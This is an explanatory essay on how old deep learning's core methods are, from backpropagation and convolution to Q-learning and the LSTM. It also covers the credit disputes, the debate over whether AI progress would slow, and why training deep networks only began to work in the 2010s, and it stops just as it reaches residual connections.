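# How old deep learning is, and why new general-purpose learning algorithms are rare

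## What does it mean to say that deep learning is old and general learning algorithms are rare?

Deep learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a network of many layers of simple computing units learns a task from examples. Chatbots, image generators and speech recognizers all use it. The field took off after 2012, but its central method is much older. In MIT Technology Review's *Is AI Riding a One-Trick Pony?* (2017), the writer and programmer James Somers wrote that nearly every AI advance his readers had heard of depended on a breakthrough about thirty years old.

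The breakthrough was backpropagation, a way of working out how much each adjustable number in a network contributed to an error. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed in 1986 that it could train networks of several layers. Twenty-six years later, Hinton and two of his students used it to beat the best existing systems at recognizing images. Somers tentatively concluded from this history that AI in 2017 might be at the end of a revolution rather than the beginning. Progress might level off if researchers had already got most of what backpropagation could give.

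That argument contains three claims, which people often run together:

- The age claim: the core methods of deep learning have existed for decades.
- The rarity claim: researchers have found few methods of comparable generality since.
- The slowdown claim: because the methods are old and new ones are rare, AI systems are narrow and progress should be slow.

Someone can accept the age claim and reject the other two. The slowdown claim can also be false while the age and rarity claims are both true, if old methods can still produce much more progress.

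### How a network learns to sort photographs

Somers used the example of a program that decides whether a photograph shows a hot dog. If the photograph is black and white and measures 100 by 100 pixels, the program receives it as 10,000 numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel.

A neural network is a chain of calculations on those numbers. Its units, called neurons, are arranged in layers. Each unit in the first layer multiplies each of the 10,000 brightness values by a separate number and adds the products. It then makes a simple adjustment to the total, such as replacing a negative total with zero, and passes on the result. The units in the next layer do the same with the numbers they receive, and so on to the last layer, which has two units, one for "hot dog" and one for "not hot dog".

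The multipliers are the weights. If there are two middle layers of 2,000 units each, 20 million weights connect the photograph to the first middle layer, 4 million connect the middle layers to each other, and 4,000 connect the second to the output, for a total of about 24 million. The architecture is the number of layers and the pattern of connections between units. An engineer chooses it before training starts, and training changes only the weights. A different architecture for the same job might connect each early unit to a small patch of the photograph instead of the whole.

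The weights start out random, so the network's first answers are random too. Training needs a measure of how wrong an answer is, called the loss. Say the photograph shows a piano, and the network gives a probability of 0.8 to "hot dog" and 0.2 to "not hot dog". One common loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, which here is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. If that probability had been 0.9, the loss would have been only about 0.11.

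LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), in a review of deep learning for the journal *Nature*, compared the weights to knobs. The gradient tells the program which way to turn them. It is a list with one entry for each weight, and each entry, as LeCun and colleagues put it, gives the amount by which the error would rise or fall if that weight went up by a tiny amount. The program then moves every weight a little in the opposite direction:

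new weight = old weight − step size × gradient

A weight of 0.130 with a gradient of 0.5 and a step size of 0.01 becomes 0.125. Backpropagation finds all 24 million gradient entries with a manageable amount of computation. After millions of photographs and small corrections, the network sorts pictures well, including ones that were not in its training set.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). As a rule of thumb, each photograph takes about six operations per weight, two to produce the answer and four to find the gradient. Somers thought a network might need 40 million pictures to learn what a hot dog looks like. One pass through that many pictures would take the small network here about 6 × 10^15 FLOP. The largest training runs of 2025 likely exceeded 10^26 FLOP, according to Inside Privacy's *International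 AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a law firm's summary of an international scientific assessment. That is about 17 billion times as much.

### A general algorithm and a general system

Nothing in the training procedure is specific to hot dogs. If an engineer replaces the photographs with sound recordings and the two labels with a list of words, the same cycle of answer, loss, gradient and correction will train a speech recognizer. A learning algorithm is a procedure that uses data or feedback to adjust a system's internal numbers so that the system does a task better. It is general-purpose if it works on many kinds of task with little or no redesign for each, as gradient training with backpropagation clearly does.

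The trained network, by contrast, can only tell hot dogs from other things, and its 24 million weights are useless for speech. This was normal in 2017, when people used a general algorithm to train a separate, specialized system for each task. A general system is a single trained model that does many tasks.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) describes how AI applications came to share more of their components over thirty years. In the 1990s, many machine learning applications could share one learning algorithm, but experts still had to write separate code for each field to turn raw images or sentences into usable features. Deep learning removed much of that manual work from about 2010, and many applications could then share an architecture as well. After 2018, they began to share the model itself, as developers adapted one large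 network, already trained on a broad body of data, to different tasks. GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights that OpenAI released in 2020, could often be adapted with only a written description of the task.

This history complicates the slowdown claim. Bommasani and colleagues did not regard these broad models as technically new, because deep networks and self-supervised learning (training on a puzzle that the data itself supplies, such as guessing a missing word) had both existed for decades. They credited the change to scale, which they attributed to faster hardware, far more training data, and the Transformer, a 2017 architecture that makes good use of parallel hardware. Of these, only the Transformer was a new network design, and it still relied on gradient training. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* treats the outcome as AI's shift from an application to a general-purpose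 technology. So general systems arrived without a new general-purpose learning algorithm to replace backpropagation, and a shortage of such algorithms cannot by itself explain why earlier systems were narrow.

### What would count as evidence

A historian can use old papers to settle much of the claim that deep learning is old, by comparing a current model's training procedure with that of a 1986 network and looking for parts with no early counterpart. An experiment could go further by building a network from only the old parts, training it with modern data and compute, and measuring how far it falls short of current models.

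People who have compared current deep learning with earlier work disagree, mostly about what counts as its core. *Exponential scaling of neural algorithms* (2017) acknowledges a few key theoretical advances but treats deep networks as not fundamentally different from those of the 1980s and 1990s. It attributes their success largely to richer data and to graphics chips that could train them at scale. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) rejects the view that the state of the art merely reflects new resources and decades-old algorithms. It lists newer ideas that helped, including attention, which raised accuracy on long sequences because the model no longer had to remember the whole input before starting its output. Both positions are tenable, because the cycle of loss, gradient and correction is old, while a good part of what a working system needs is recent.

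Dates are also hard to pin down, because a first idea, a version that works and a more efficient version can be decades apart. The 1986 paper on backpropagation came 26 years before a version beat its rivals at image recognition, in 2012. FlashAttention, which Stanford researchers introduced in 2022, is an example of a more efficient version, because it lets a Transformer use memory better without changing what the model computes. Someone who counts only first ideas will find very little after 1990, but will find a steady stream of advances if they include every improvement that made a method practical to run.

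The rarity claim depends heavily on that choice. Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI* counts only four breakthroughs behind today's language models: deep networks in 2012, the Transformer in 2017, training on human ratings of text in 2022, and reasoning models, which learn from automatic checks on their answers, in 2024. It argues that these rest on two older mechanisms. One is learning to predict the right answer, with a loss that goes back to Claude Shannon's work in the 1940s. The other is reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards, in a form that dates from 1992. On this account, the new element each time was a source of data: labeled images, the text of the web, human judgments, and tools such as calculators and compilers that can verify an answer.

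Four breakthroughs in twelve years is a low number only if earlier decades produced more, or if other sciences do. Any such count may also miss recent breakthroughs, because if a method can take 26 years to prove itself, an equally important idea from 2015 might still look like a failure. Hinton told Somers that most conference papers were minor variations on existing work, and that few researchers asked what was deficient in it. His remark is good evidence about what researchers were trying, but much weaker evidence about how many new algorithms there were to find.

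Evidence for a slowdown has to come from comparing forecasts with what happened. It also matters whether progress depends on new algorithms. Freethink reports that one group spent about a year adjusting a state-space model, a different architecture from the Transformer, until it performed about as well as a Transformer trained on the same data. Freethink infers that the data limits what any model can learn. If so, new data may matter much more than new architectures. But two models can perform equally well without either reaching such a limit, so this one result is weak evidence for a claim about all models.

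### The slowdown claim since 2017

Somers phrased his worry as a possibility, and others soon put it more firmly. In 2018 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in *Deep Learning* that the technique might well be approaching a wall, and he made the case again in 2022 in Nautilus' *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. But Axios' *A reality check for AI hubris* (2019) reported a prediction by the researcher Pedro Domingos that deep learning alone could drive another twenty years of advances, while the investor Frank Chen had guessed forty. The article also raised the fear that, if progress did run out, years of focusing on deep learning would have crowded out the next breakthrough.

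Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms*, published in 2016, a year before Somers's article, made the boldest of the optimistic forecasts. It suggested that existing algorithms and hardware might be enough for machines to pass standardized exams and write long creative works within a few years, if they were trained on the right data.

Systems in 2026 are far broader and stronger than those of 2017, when Somers described a program that correctly captioned a pile of doughnuts but then described a girl brushing her teeth as a boy with a baseball bat. By September 2026, Sakana AI (2026), a research company in Japan, was describing current systems as able to converse expertly on almost any topic, compose music, generate video, program whole applications and contribute insights to long-standing problems in mathematics. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in *International AI Safety Report 2026*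 that leading systems matched or exceeded experts on standardized tests in many fields, from undergraduate law to graduate science. Freethink cited language models' score of 5% on a mathematics olympiad exam in early 2025 as a reason to suspect a plateau, but before the end of that year leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on the questions of the International Mathematical Olympiad.

The slowdown claim was therefore wrong as a forecast for the years after 2017. Its defenders can reply that the Transformer, which appeared in the same year as Somers's article, was the new idea that deep learning needed. That reply preserves the link between new ideas and progress, but it makes the Transformer evidence against the rarity claim. It also weakens the Edge forecast, which assumed that the algorithms of 2016 would be enough.

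The other reply to Marcus is that the wall is further off. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the publication Transformer, finds little hard evidence that larger models will stop improving soon, but quotes prominent researchers who doubt that size will be enough. Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer, does not expect scaled-up language models to reach human-level AI. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, describes 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, now giving way to an age of research. Sakana AI concedes that researchers can keep making progress by adjusting the standard components, but would find it surprising if no major breakthroughs were left. The company has set up a group to look for them, so it is not a neutral judge. None of these statements gives a date by which progress will stop, so they are harder to refute than Marcus's claim,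 but also less informative.

In 2017, a narrow AI system was one that was competent at a single task. Bengio and colleagues describe a different pattern in the systems of early 2026, which they call "jagged". The same model could answer expert-level science questions and still struggle to count the objects in a picture, reason about physical space or recover from a basic error in a long piece of work. Anyone who now blames old methods for the limits of AI has to explain why those methods produce such uneven failures in systems that already do so much else.

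## Which parts of deep learning date from the 1980s?

Most of the core methods of deep learning had been published by the end of 1989, including backpropagation, convolution, recurrent networks and two methods of learning from rewards. Several of the ideas behind them are much older. The LSTM, a network with a long-lasting memory, followed in 1997. Backpropagation is the most important of these methods because nearly every current network uses it to compute gradients. Researchers also argue about its origin more than that of any other method.

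### Backpropagation in numbers

The hot-dog program needed a gradient entry for each of its 24 million weights. A network with six weights can show where these entries come from. It has two inputs, two hidden units called A and B, and one output unit. Hidden units lie between the inputs and the output, so the training data does not specify their correct values. Suppose the inputs are 1 and 2, and the correct output, or target, is 1.

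The units work like those of Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*. Each one adds up its weighted inputs and applies the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−total), which turns any total into a number between 0 and 1. With arbitrary starting weights, the forward pass from inputs to output goes like this:

- Unit A: 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.0, which becomes 0.731.
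- Unit B: 0.6 × 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0, which becomes 0.5.
- Output unit: 1.0 × 0.731 − 2.0 × 0.5 = −0.269, which becomes 0.433.

The error, in the 1986 paper's measure, is half the squared difference between output and target: ½ × (0.433 − 1)² = 0.161.

The backward pass uses the chain rule of calculus. If a weight affects a unit's total, and the total affects the error, then the weight's effect on the error is the product of the two rates of change. The program starts at the output and works back:

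1. The error changes with the output at the rate 0.433 − 1 = −0.567. The minus sign means that a higher output would reduce the error.
2. The output changes with the output unit's total at the rate 0.433 × (1 − 0.433) = 0.246, which is the slope of the logistic function at that point.
3. The error therefore changes with that total at the rate −0.567 × 0.246 = −0.139.
4. The weight from A to the output multiplies A's value of 0.731, so its gradient is −0.139 × 0.731 = −0.102.
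5. A's value reaches the output through a weight of 1.0, and the slope of A's own logistic function is 0.731 × 0.269 = 0.197. The error changes with A's total at the rate −0.139 × 1.0 × 0.197 = −0.0274.
6. The weight from the second input to A multiplies an input of 2, so its gradient is −0.0274 × 2 = −0.055.

With a step size of 1, that last weight changes from 0.3 to 0.3 − 1 × (−0.055) = 0.355. The same kind of arithmetic gives the other four gradients. Unit B connects to the output through a negative weight, so the weights leading into B go down instead of up. Updating all six weights once raises the output for these inputs from 0.433 to 0.509 and lowers the error from 0.161 to 0.121.

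A programmer could find the same gradients by raising each weight slightly in turn, rerunning the network and noting the change in the error. With 24 million weights, that would take 24 million extra runs for every correction. Backpropagation needs only one backward pass, because it calculates each unit's rate (such as the −0.139 above) once and reuses it for every weight further back. Griewank (2012), in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, uses the term "cheap gradient principle" for the fact that a full gradient takes only a small multiple of the computation needed for the original calculation, however many variables there are. Training a network with billions of weights would be impractical without backpropagation.

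### From the perceptron to the 1986 paper

Gradient descent is much older than neural networks. Schmidhuber (2022), in *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning*, traces the chain rule to Gottfried Leibniz in 1676 and gradient descent to Augustin-Louis Cauchy in 1847. He credits Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro (1951) with stochastic gradient descent, which makes each correction to the weights using a random sample of the data instead of all of it.

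In the late 1950s, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built the Mark I Perceptron, a machine for recognizing images. It had a 400-pixel camera, 512 adjustable weights and eight outputs, according to *Between the Booms* in Communications of the ACM. Rosenblatt's usual design had a hidden layer, but he wired that layer at random and trained only the output layer. In 1962 he wrote of "back-propagating" errors to hidden units, but he meant a set of rough rules that did not use gradients.

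His units could output only 0 or 1, which was a serious obstacle because the slope of such a unit is zero everywhere except at the point where it switches. If the 0.246 in the worked example were zero, every gradient would be zero too, and the network would learn nothing. Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff trained a single layer by gradient descent in the early 1960s, then tried for years to train two layers and failed. Liu's *backstory of backpropagation* quotes Widrow's later explanation that the method needs smooth units and that no one knew this at the time.

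Some researchers did train deeper networks in the 1960s. In 1965 Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa, working in Soviet Ukraine, published a method that adds layers one at a time. It fits each layer by regression (finding the formula that best matches the data), then uses separate data to discard units that do not help. By 1971 Ivakhnenko had described a network with eight layers. In Japan in 1967, Shun-ichi Amari proposed training all the layers together by stochastic gradient descent. He and a student tried it on a five-layer network in which two layers could learn.

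Control engineers needed gradients to work out how to adjust a long series of steering decisions to get the best final result. Henry Kelley in 1960 and Arthur Bryson in 1961 calculated these gradients by passing derivatives back from each stage to the one before, much as backpropagation does between layers.

Seppo Linnainmaa described the general, efficient form of backpropagation in his 1970 master's thesis in Helsinki. He was studying how rounding errors add up in a long computation and did not mention neural networks, but his method works for any calculation made of simple differentiable steps. He first published some of the results in English in 1976, and Griewank reports that they drew little response until Griewank telephoned him in the late 1980s. Griewank also reports that Ostrowski, a chemical engineering researcher, had discovered the method about five years before Linnainmaa, so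 the date of the first derivation is uncertain.

Paul Werbos arrived at backpropagation around 1971 as a doctoral student at Harvard, while trying to turn Freud's idea of psychic energy into mathematics. By Werbos's account, his committee doubted that the method would work, and later objected that it was too simple for a Harvard thesis. He graduated in 1974 after using it to fit a model of nationalism to political data. Schmidhuber (2014) wrote in *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* that Werbos first applied the method to neural networks in 1981, but gave the year as 1982 in a later history.

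David Rumelhart reinvented backpropagation in 1982 without knowing of this work. Geoffrey Hinton told him it would fail because hidden units would receive identical corrections and never become different if all the weights started out equal, and because gradient descent would get stuck in a poor solution that no small change could improve. Random starting weights solved the first problem, and the second turned out to be rare in practice. Hinton spent more than a year on another method before he programmed backpropagation over a weekend.

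The 1986 paper by Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that hidden units could learn useful features on their own. In one test, a network had to determine whether a row of six on-or-off inputs was symmetrical. No single input gives any information about the answer, so the network needs hidden units. It learned the task with two of them after 1,425 passes through the 64 possible patterns. The weights into each hidden unit were equal and opposite on either side of the midpoint, so the inputs from a symmetrical pattern canceled out.

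The other test used two family trees, one English and one Italian, with the same structure. The network received a person and a relationship, such as "Colin" and "aunt", and had to name the relative. It trained on 100 of the 104 facts and got the remaining four right. Each person had a separate input unit, so the inputs did not indicate anyone's nationality or generation. Yet one hidden unit came to represent nationality, another generation and another the branch of the family. Four test cases are very few, but the hidden units showed how the network generalized. Rumelhart and colleagues named David Parker and Yann LeCun as independent discoverers of variants of the method, but did not cite Linnainmaa or Werbos.

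### Convolution, recurrence and the Boltzmann machine

Convolution is a way of connecting units that suits images. A filter is a small grid of weights, say 5 by 5. The network multiplies the filter by a patch of pixels, adds the products, shifts the filter along and repeats until it has covered the picture. The sums form a map of where one small pattern, such as a vertical edge, occurs. The filter has 25 weights whatever the size of the picture, whereas each unit in the first middle layer of the hot-dog network had 10,000. Further layers combine neighboring positions, so a small shift of the object makes little difference.

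Kunihiko Fukushima introduced this design in 1979 in a network called the neocognitron. He drew on studies of the cat's visual cortex, where some cells respond to edges at a particular angle. Schmidhuber considers the architecture very similar to that of the networks that won image contests around 2011. But Fukushima did not use backpropagation. He set some weights in advance and adjusted others with a local rule that needed no correct answers, in which units compete and the most active one wins.

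Alex Waibel combined convolution with backpropagation for speech in 1987. LeCun's team at Bell Labs did the same for handwritten digits in 1989, showing that gradient training could make Fukushima's earlier architecture useful. The only change backpropagation needs for convolution is to add up each weight's gradients from all the positions where the filter is applied. The US Postal Service, which wanted machines to read ZIP codes, supplied LeCun's team with the training digits. In 1996 the company NCR put Bell Labs' digit recognition into its commercial check readers.

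A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and feeds some of its own values back into the next step:

new state = f(w × current input + u × previous state)

Here f is a function such as the logistic, and w and u are weights that stay the same at every step. After three words, the state depends on all three. In 1972 Amari published a recurrent network that learned, although its basic form settled on a stored pattern instead of processing a sequence. John Hopfield published the same kind of network in 1982, and it is now usually called a Hopfield network.

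To train a recurrent network on sequences, a programmer "unrolls" it. A run of three steps becomes an ordinary three-layer network with identical weights in each layer, which backpropagation can train. IEEE's *Backpropagation through time* explains that the gradient for each weight is the sum of its contributions from all the steps. Werbos described this procedure in his 1974 thesis, and Rumelhart and colleagues described it in 1986. Michael Jordan in 1986 and Jeffrey Elman in 1990 used versions that needed less computation because they passed the error back only one step.

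Hinton's preferred alternative to backpropagation was the Boltzmann machine, which he developed with Terrence Sejnowski in 1983. Its units switch on and off at random, with probabilities that depend on the weights between them. To train it, the program measures how often each pair of connected units is on together, once with some units fixed to match the data and once with the network running freely. If two units are on together 70% of the time with the data and 50% without it, the weight between them rises in proportion to the difference, 0.2. The network gradually learns to produce patterns like those in the data.

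The rule is simple and updates each weight using information only from the two units it connects. For a while Hinton thought the brain must work this way. But both percentages are estimates from random samples, and the difference between them is even noisier, so learning was very slow. Sejnowski found that backpropagation was about ten times faster. The Boltzmann machine is a general-purpose learning algorithm from the 1980s that mostly fell out of use.

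### Learning from rewards

Backpropagation needs a measure of error, but a program that plays chess may get no feedback until the game ends. Temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton set out in general form in 1988, lets the program learn from its own later predictions. Suppose it rates its chance of winning at 0.50 and, one move later, at 0.70. The later estimate is probably better because it uses more information, so the program moves the earlier one toward it:

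new value = old value + step size × (reward + discount × next value − old value)

The discount makes distant rewards count for less. With no reward yet, a discount of 1 and a step size of 0.1, the estimate for the earlier position becomes 0.50 + 0.1 × (0.70 − 0.50) = 0.52. When the game ends, the actual result corrects the last estimate, and over many games these corrections spread back to earlier positions.

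Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in his 1989 doctoral thesis at Cambridge, estimates the value of each action in each situation. Suppose a program's estimate for turning left is 2. It turns left, receives a reward of 1, and reaches a situation where its highest estimate for any action is 3. With a discount of 0.9, this experience gives turning left a value of 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7. With a step size of 0.1, the program moves its old estimate a tenth of the way toward 3.7, from 2 to 2.17. Because the calculation always uses the best next action, rather than the one the program actually takes, the program can learn the best actions even while it tries worse ones.

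Temporal-difference learning and Q-learning both build on dynamic programming, Richard Bellman's technique from the 1950s for solving a series of decisions by working back from the end. Dynamic programming requires a model of how each action changes the situation, but the two later methods need only experience. In their simplest form, they keep a table of values. For larger problems, a neural network trained with backpropagation can estimate the values. Gerald Tesauro did this with temporal-difference learning in a strong backgammon program in the early 1990s, and DeepMind did it with Q-learning for Atari video games in 2013.

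Some of modern reinforcement learning dates from the 1990s. In 1992, Williams, who co-wrote the 1986 backpropagation paper, published an influential method that directly raises the probability of actions that led to high rewards, without using the table of values. Freethink counted this form of reinforcement learning among the foundations of current language models.

### The LSTM

Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the LSTM in 1997. In an ordinary recurrent network, the error signal tends to shrink or grow at every step on its way back, so the network rarely learns to connect events that are far apart. The LSTM adds memory cells that keep their contents unless the network changes them:

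new memory = old memory + input gate × new content

The input gate is a unit with a value between 0 and 1, and the network learns when to open it. If a cell holds 0.8 and its input gate stays at 0, the cell still holds 0.8 after 1,000 steps, and the error signal can pass back through those steps without fading. An output gate controls when the rest of the network can use the memory. A later version added a "forget gate", which multiplies the old memory and so lets the network clear it.

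Schmidhuber reports that the LSTM solved tasks in which the error signal had to pass through 1,000 or more steps. From 2009, LSTM networks won handwriting contests, and companies later used them widely for speech recognition and translation. The LSTM was the main general addition to deep learning in the decade after 1989, but it is an architecture, trained by backpropagation and gradient descent like the networks of 1986.

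### Who deserves the credit

Researchers mostly agree on when these papers and theses appeared, but they disagree about how to divide the credit. Schmidhuber's histories give the most credit to whoever first published an idea. He complains that researchers who republished backpropagation in the 1980s failed to cite earlier work, even in later surveys. His 2015 *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy"* accused LeCun, Bengio and Hinton of leaving the inventors of backpropagation out of their *Nature* review.

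Bengio, LeCun and Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science. Their Turing lecture, *Deep Learning for AI*, concentrates on what made the methods work. Its section on the rise of deep learning starts in the early 2000s and credits graphics chips, large datasets, better software and a few technical advances that made deep networks easier to train. It names neither Linnainmaa nor Werbos. The lecture cites Rumelhart's work as the first demonstration that a network can learn to represent words and other symbols as patterns of activity.

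Hinton does not claim to have invented backpropagation. When Schmidhuber criticized a prize citation that credited Hinton with it, Hinton replied that Rumelhart had invented it independently, long after people in other fields, and that he and his co-authors had not known the history when they first published (quoted in Synced's *Who Invented Backpropagation?*, 2020). He claimed only to have clearly shown that it could learn interesting internal representations, and said this made it popular. Schmidhuber agrees in his 2014 survey that the 1986 paper did much to popularize the method.

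Schmidhuber has a good case on the narrower complaint about citations. The 1986 paper could not cite work its authors did not know about, but that does not excuse the omission in later surveys. However, he is a party to the dispute, and he acknowledges an apparent conflict of interest because his history gives a prominent place to his own group's work. Some of his claims are also harder to settle than Linnainmaa's. For example, he describes a network he published in 1991 as a form of Transformer. Whether it is one depends on how similar two designs must be to count as the same idea.

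Liu separates "priority", or being first, from "paternity", or having influenced later work. He credits Linnainmaa only with priority, Rumelhart only with paternity, and Werbos with both. The case for Werbos's influence is weaker, because Rumelhart said that he had not known of Werbos's work.

The age of each method depends on what one counts as its beginning:

| Method | First derivation | First use in a neural network | First convincing demonstration |
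|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | About 1960 in control theory; 1970 in general form | 1981 or 1982 | 1986 |
| Convolution | 1979 | 1979; with backpropagation, 1987 | 1989 |
| Q-learning | 1989 | Early 1990s | 2013 |
| LSTM | 1997 | 1997 | 2009 |

The last column requires the most judgment, because people differ on what is convincing. Someone who wants proof of commercial value could date convolution to the check readers of 1996. But demonstrations are a better guide than derivations to how often researchers find general methods. A reader of Linnainmaa's thesis in 1970 would have found a technique for analyzing rounding errors and had little reason to see it as a general-purpose learning algorithm.

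### How accurate is "largely from the 1980s"?

Deep learning's learning algorithms can fairly be dated to the 1980s. By the end of 1989, researchers had used backpropagation to train layered, convolutional and recurrent networks, and had developed temporal-difference learning and Q-learning. Much of this work combined older parts, such as the chain rule, gradient descent and Fukushima's architecture. Researchers in the 1980s discovered that these parts worked together, and they developed a general theory of learning from delayed rewards.

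Many of deep learning's architectures, and many of the techniques that make training reliable, do not date from the 1980s. Some are older. Fukushima used rectified linear units, which replace a negative total with zero, in 1969, but researchers took about four more decades to find that they made deep networks much easier to train. Others came later, including the LSTM, the Transformer, and the shortcut connections that allowed networks of a hundred or more layers in 2015. Dropout, which switches off random units during training so that the network does not depend too much on any one of them, became popular in the 2010s, although Stephen Hanson had published a related method in 1990.

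Depth is the part of deep learning least typical of the 1980s. Backpropagation can in principle train a network with any number of layers, but most networks of that decade had only one or a few hidden layers. Schmidhuber writes that extra layers often brought no measurable benefit. Many practitioners took comfort in a theorem that a single large enough hidden layer can approximate any continuous function to any desired accuracy. The theorem does not establish how large the layer must be or whether gradient descent will find the right weights.

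## Why did methods from the 1980s take until the 2010s to work well?

By the 1990s, most machine learning researchers had given up on backpropagation. It seemed unable to make good use of several hidden layers, except in a few designs such as convolutional networks, and it worked badly in recurrent networks. Hinton gave this account in lecture slides from early 2015, *Introduction to Deep Learning & Deep Belief Nets*, and added that everyone had drawn the wrong conclusions about the cause. He listed four real reasons for the failure:

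- Labeled datasets were thousands of times too small.
- Computers were millions of times too slow.
- Researchers chose the starting weights badly.
- They used the wrong non-linearity, which is the simple adjustment a unit makes to its total before passing it on.

Nobody in 1986 could have supplied the data or computing power that deep learning needed. But better starting weights and a better non-linearity take only a line or two of code, so someone might have found them decades earlier. Depending on which obstacle mattered most, researchers either overlooked simple improvements to their central method for 25 years or already had a sound method but lacked the data and hardware to make it work well.

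### How the error signal fades

In the six-weight network, the backward pass multiplied the error signal by a weight and by the slope of the logistic function, or sigmoid, each time it moved back a layer. *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022) gives this slope as s × (1 − s), where s is the unit's output. The slope is at most 0.25, when s is 0.5. When s is 0.99, the slope is about 0.01, and engineers call such a unit saturated.

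If the weights are around 1, each layer therefore cuts the signal to a quarter or less. After ten layers, the most that can remain is

0.25^10 ≈ 0.00000095

or about one millionth. The layers nearest the photograph then hardly learn at all. A larger step size is no remedy, because a step a million times larger would wreck the weights near the output. This is the vanishing gradient problem.

Larger weights can offset the shrinkage, since a weight of 4 times a slope of 0.25 is exactly 1. But large weights also produce large totals, which saturate the units. And if the product is greater than 1, the signal explodes. A factor of 1.5 per layer multiplies the signal by about 58 after ten layers and by more than 600 million after fifty.

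The problem is worst in recurrent networks, because every time step acts as another layer. According to *Understanding LSTM* (2019), standard recurrent networks cannot connect events more than five to ten steps apart. Sepp Hochreiter, a student of Schmidhuber's, worked out the reason in 1991. In *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013), Schmidhuber describes two early remedies from his group: a stack of recurrent networks that partly overcame the problem in 1991, and the LSTM of 1997. So researchers understood the problem and had some working remedies about fifteen years before deep learning took off.

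### Poor starting weights

In 2006, Hinton's group revived interest in deep networks by introducing an early form of pretraining. Each layer first learns, without labels, to model the output of the layer below. Once all the layers have done this, backpropagation adjusts all the weights using labeled examples. In an earlier talk, *Deep Learning for Images, Soundwaves, and Character Strings*, Hinton presented this as a solution to both the shortage of labels and the difficulty of training. In 2009, a network trained this way made errors on 23.0% of speech sounds in a standard test, compared with a previous best of 24.4%.

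Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, asked why ordinary random weights did so much worse. They started with the variance of the values in each layer. A unit with n inputs adds up n products. If the weights are random with mean zero and variance V, the variance of the sum is n × V times the variance of the inputs. Researchers usually drew each weight uniformly from the range between −1/√n and 1/√n, which has a variance of 1/(3n). This made n × V equal to one third, so each layer cut the variance to a third, and only 1/243 of it was left after five layers. The error signal shrank in the same way as it passed back through the network.

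To keep the variance steady, n × V has to equal 1. When all layers have the same width, this requires widening the range by a factor of √3. For layers of 1,000 units, the limits go from ±0.032 to ±0.055.

Glorot and Bengio tested the change on networks with five hidden layers of 1,000 units each. The units used the hyperbolic tangent, or tanh, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1 and has a slope of 1 at zero. On the task of naming the shapes in computer-generated pictures of triangles, parallelograms and ellipses, the wider range cut the error from 27.15% to 15.60%. The improvement was smaller on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, where the error fell from 1.76% to 1.64%, and on two sets of small photographs, where it fell by two or three percentage points.

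The arithmetic is only a partial explanation. A weight's gradient depends on both the value coming from the layer below and the error signal coming from the layer above. With the old starting weights, values shrank on the way up and errors shrank on the way down. These effects canceled, so the weight gradients started out about the same size in every layer. This surprised Glorot and Bengio at first, and they acknowledged that they could not explain many of their observations.

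### The wrong non-linearity

The sigmoid did far worse than tanh in the same experiments. Its error on the shape pictures was 82.61%, compared with about 89% for random guessing among the nine answers. Glorot and Bengio suggested that the top hidden layer at first passes on nothing useful, so training pushes its outputs toward zero. A tanh unit can keep learning there because its curve is steepest at zero, but a sigmoid unit with an output of zero is saturated and blocks the error signal for every layer below. A sigmoid network with four hidden layers got out of this state after about 100 rounds of training, but one with five never did.

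LeCun's digit network had already used tanh in 1989, so researchers had a way to avoid the worst activation function long before 2010.

The rectified linear unit goes further because its slope is exactly 1 whenever the total is positive, so ten active units in a row multiply the signal by 1^10, or 1. Inactive units output zero, have a slope of zero and pass nothing back. Glorot, Bordes and Bengio argued in *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* (2011) that this does no harm as long as some units in each layer are active, and about half of them are active at the start of training.

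*Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* compared rectified and tanh units in networks with two or three hidden layers on four image datasets. Without pretraining, the rectified networks had lower error on all four, by between 0.14 percentage points on MNIST (1.43% against 1.57%) and 3.8 points on distorted characters (32.64% against 36.46%). Pretraining reduced the rectified network's error on MNIST to 1.20% but made no real difference on the two largest datasets. In speech recognition, Tóth's *Phone Recognition with Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* found that rectified networks with four or five hidden layers performed as well without pretraining as pretrained networks did.

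These results changed how researchers saw the contribution of the 2006 pretraining method. Hinton wrote in his 2015 slides that training works without pretraining, and that pretraining mainly helps when labels are scarce. In their Turing lecture, Bengio and colleagues call pretraining's effect on training historically important because it overcame the common belief that deep networks were hard to train.

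Rectified units are the best example of a technique that researchers could have had earlier, since Fukushima had used them in 1969. They also need different starting weights. Because about half of them output zero, n × V has to be 2 instead of 1. With the 2010 recipe, the signal shrinks by a factor of √2 at every layer, or about 33,000 over 30 layers. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reports that a 22-layer network learned with either recipe, but a 30-layer one learned only with the corrected weights. Even then, the 30-layer network misclassified 38.56% of test images, compared with 33.82% for a 14-layer network.

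### Residual connections

A residual connection adds a block's input to its output:

output = F(input) + input

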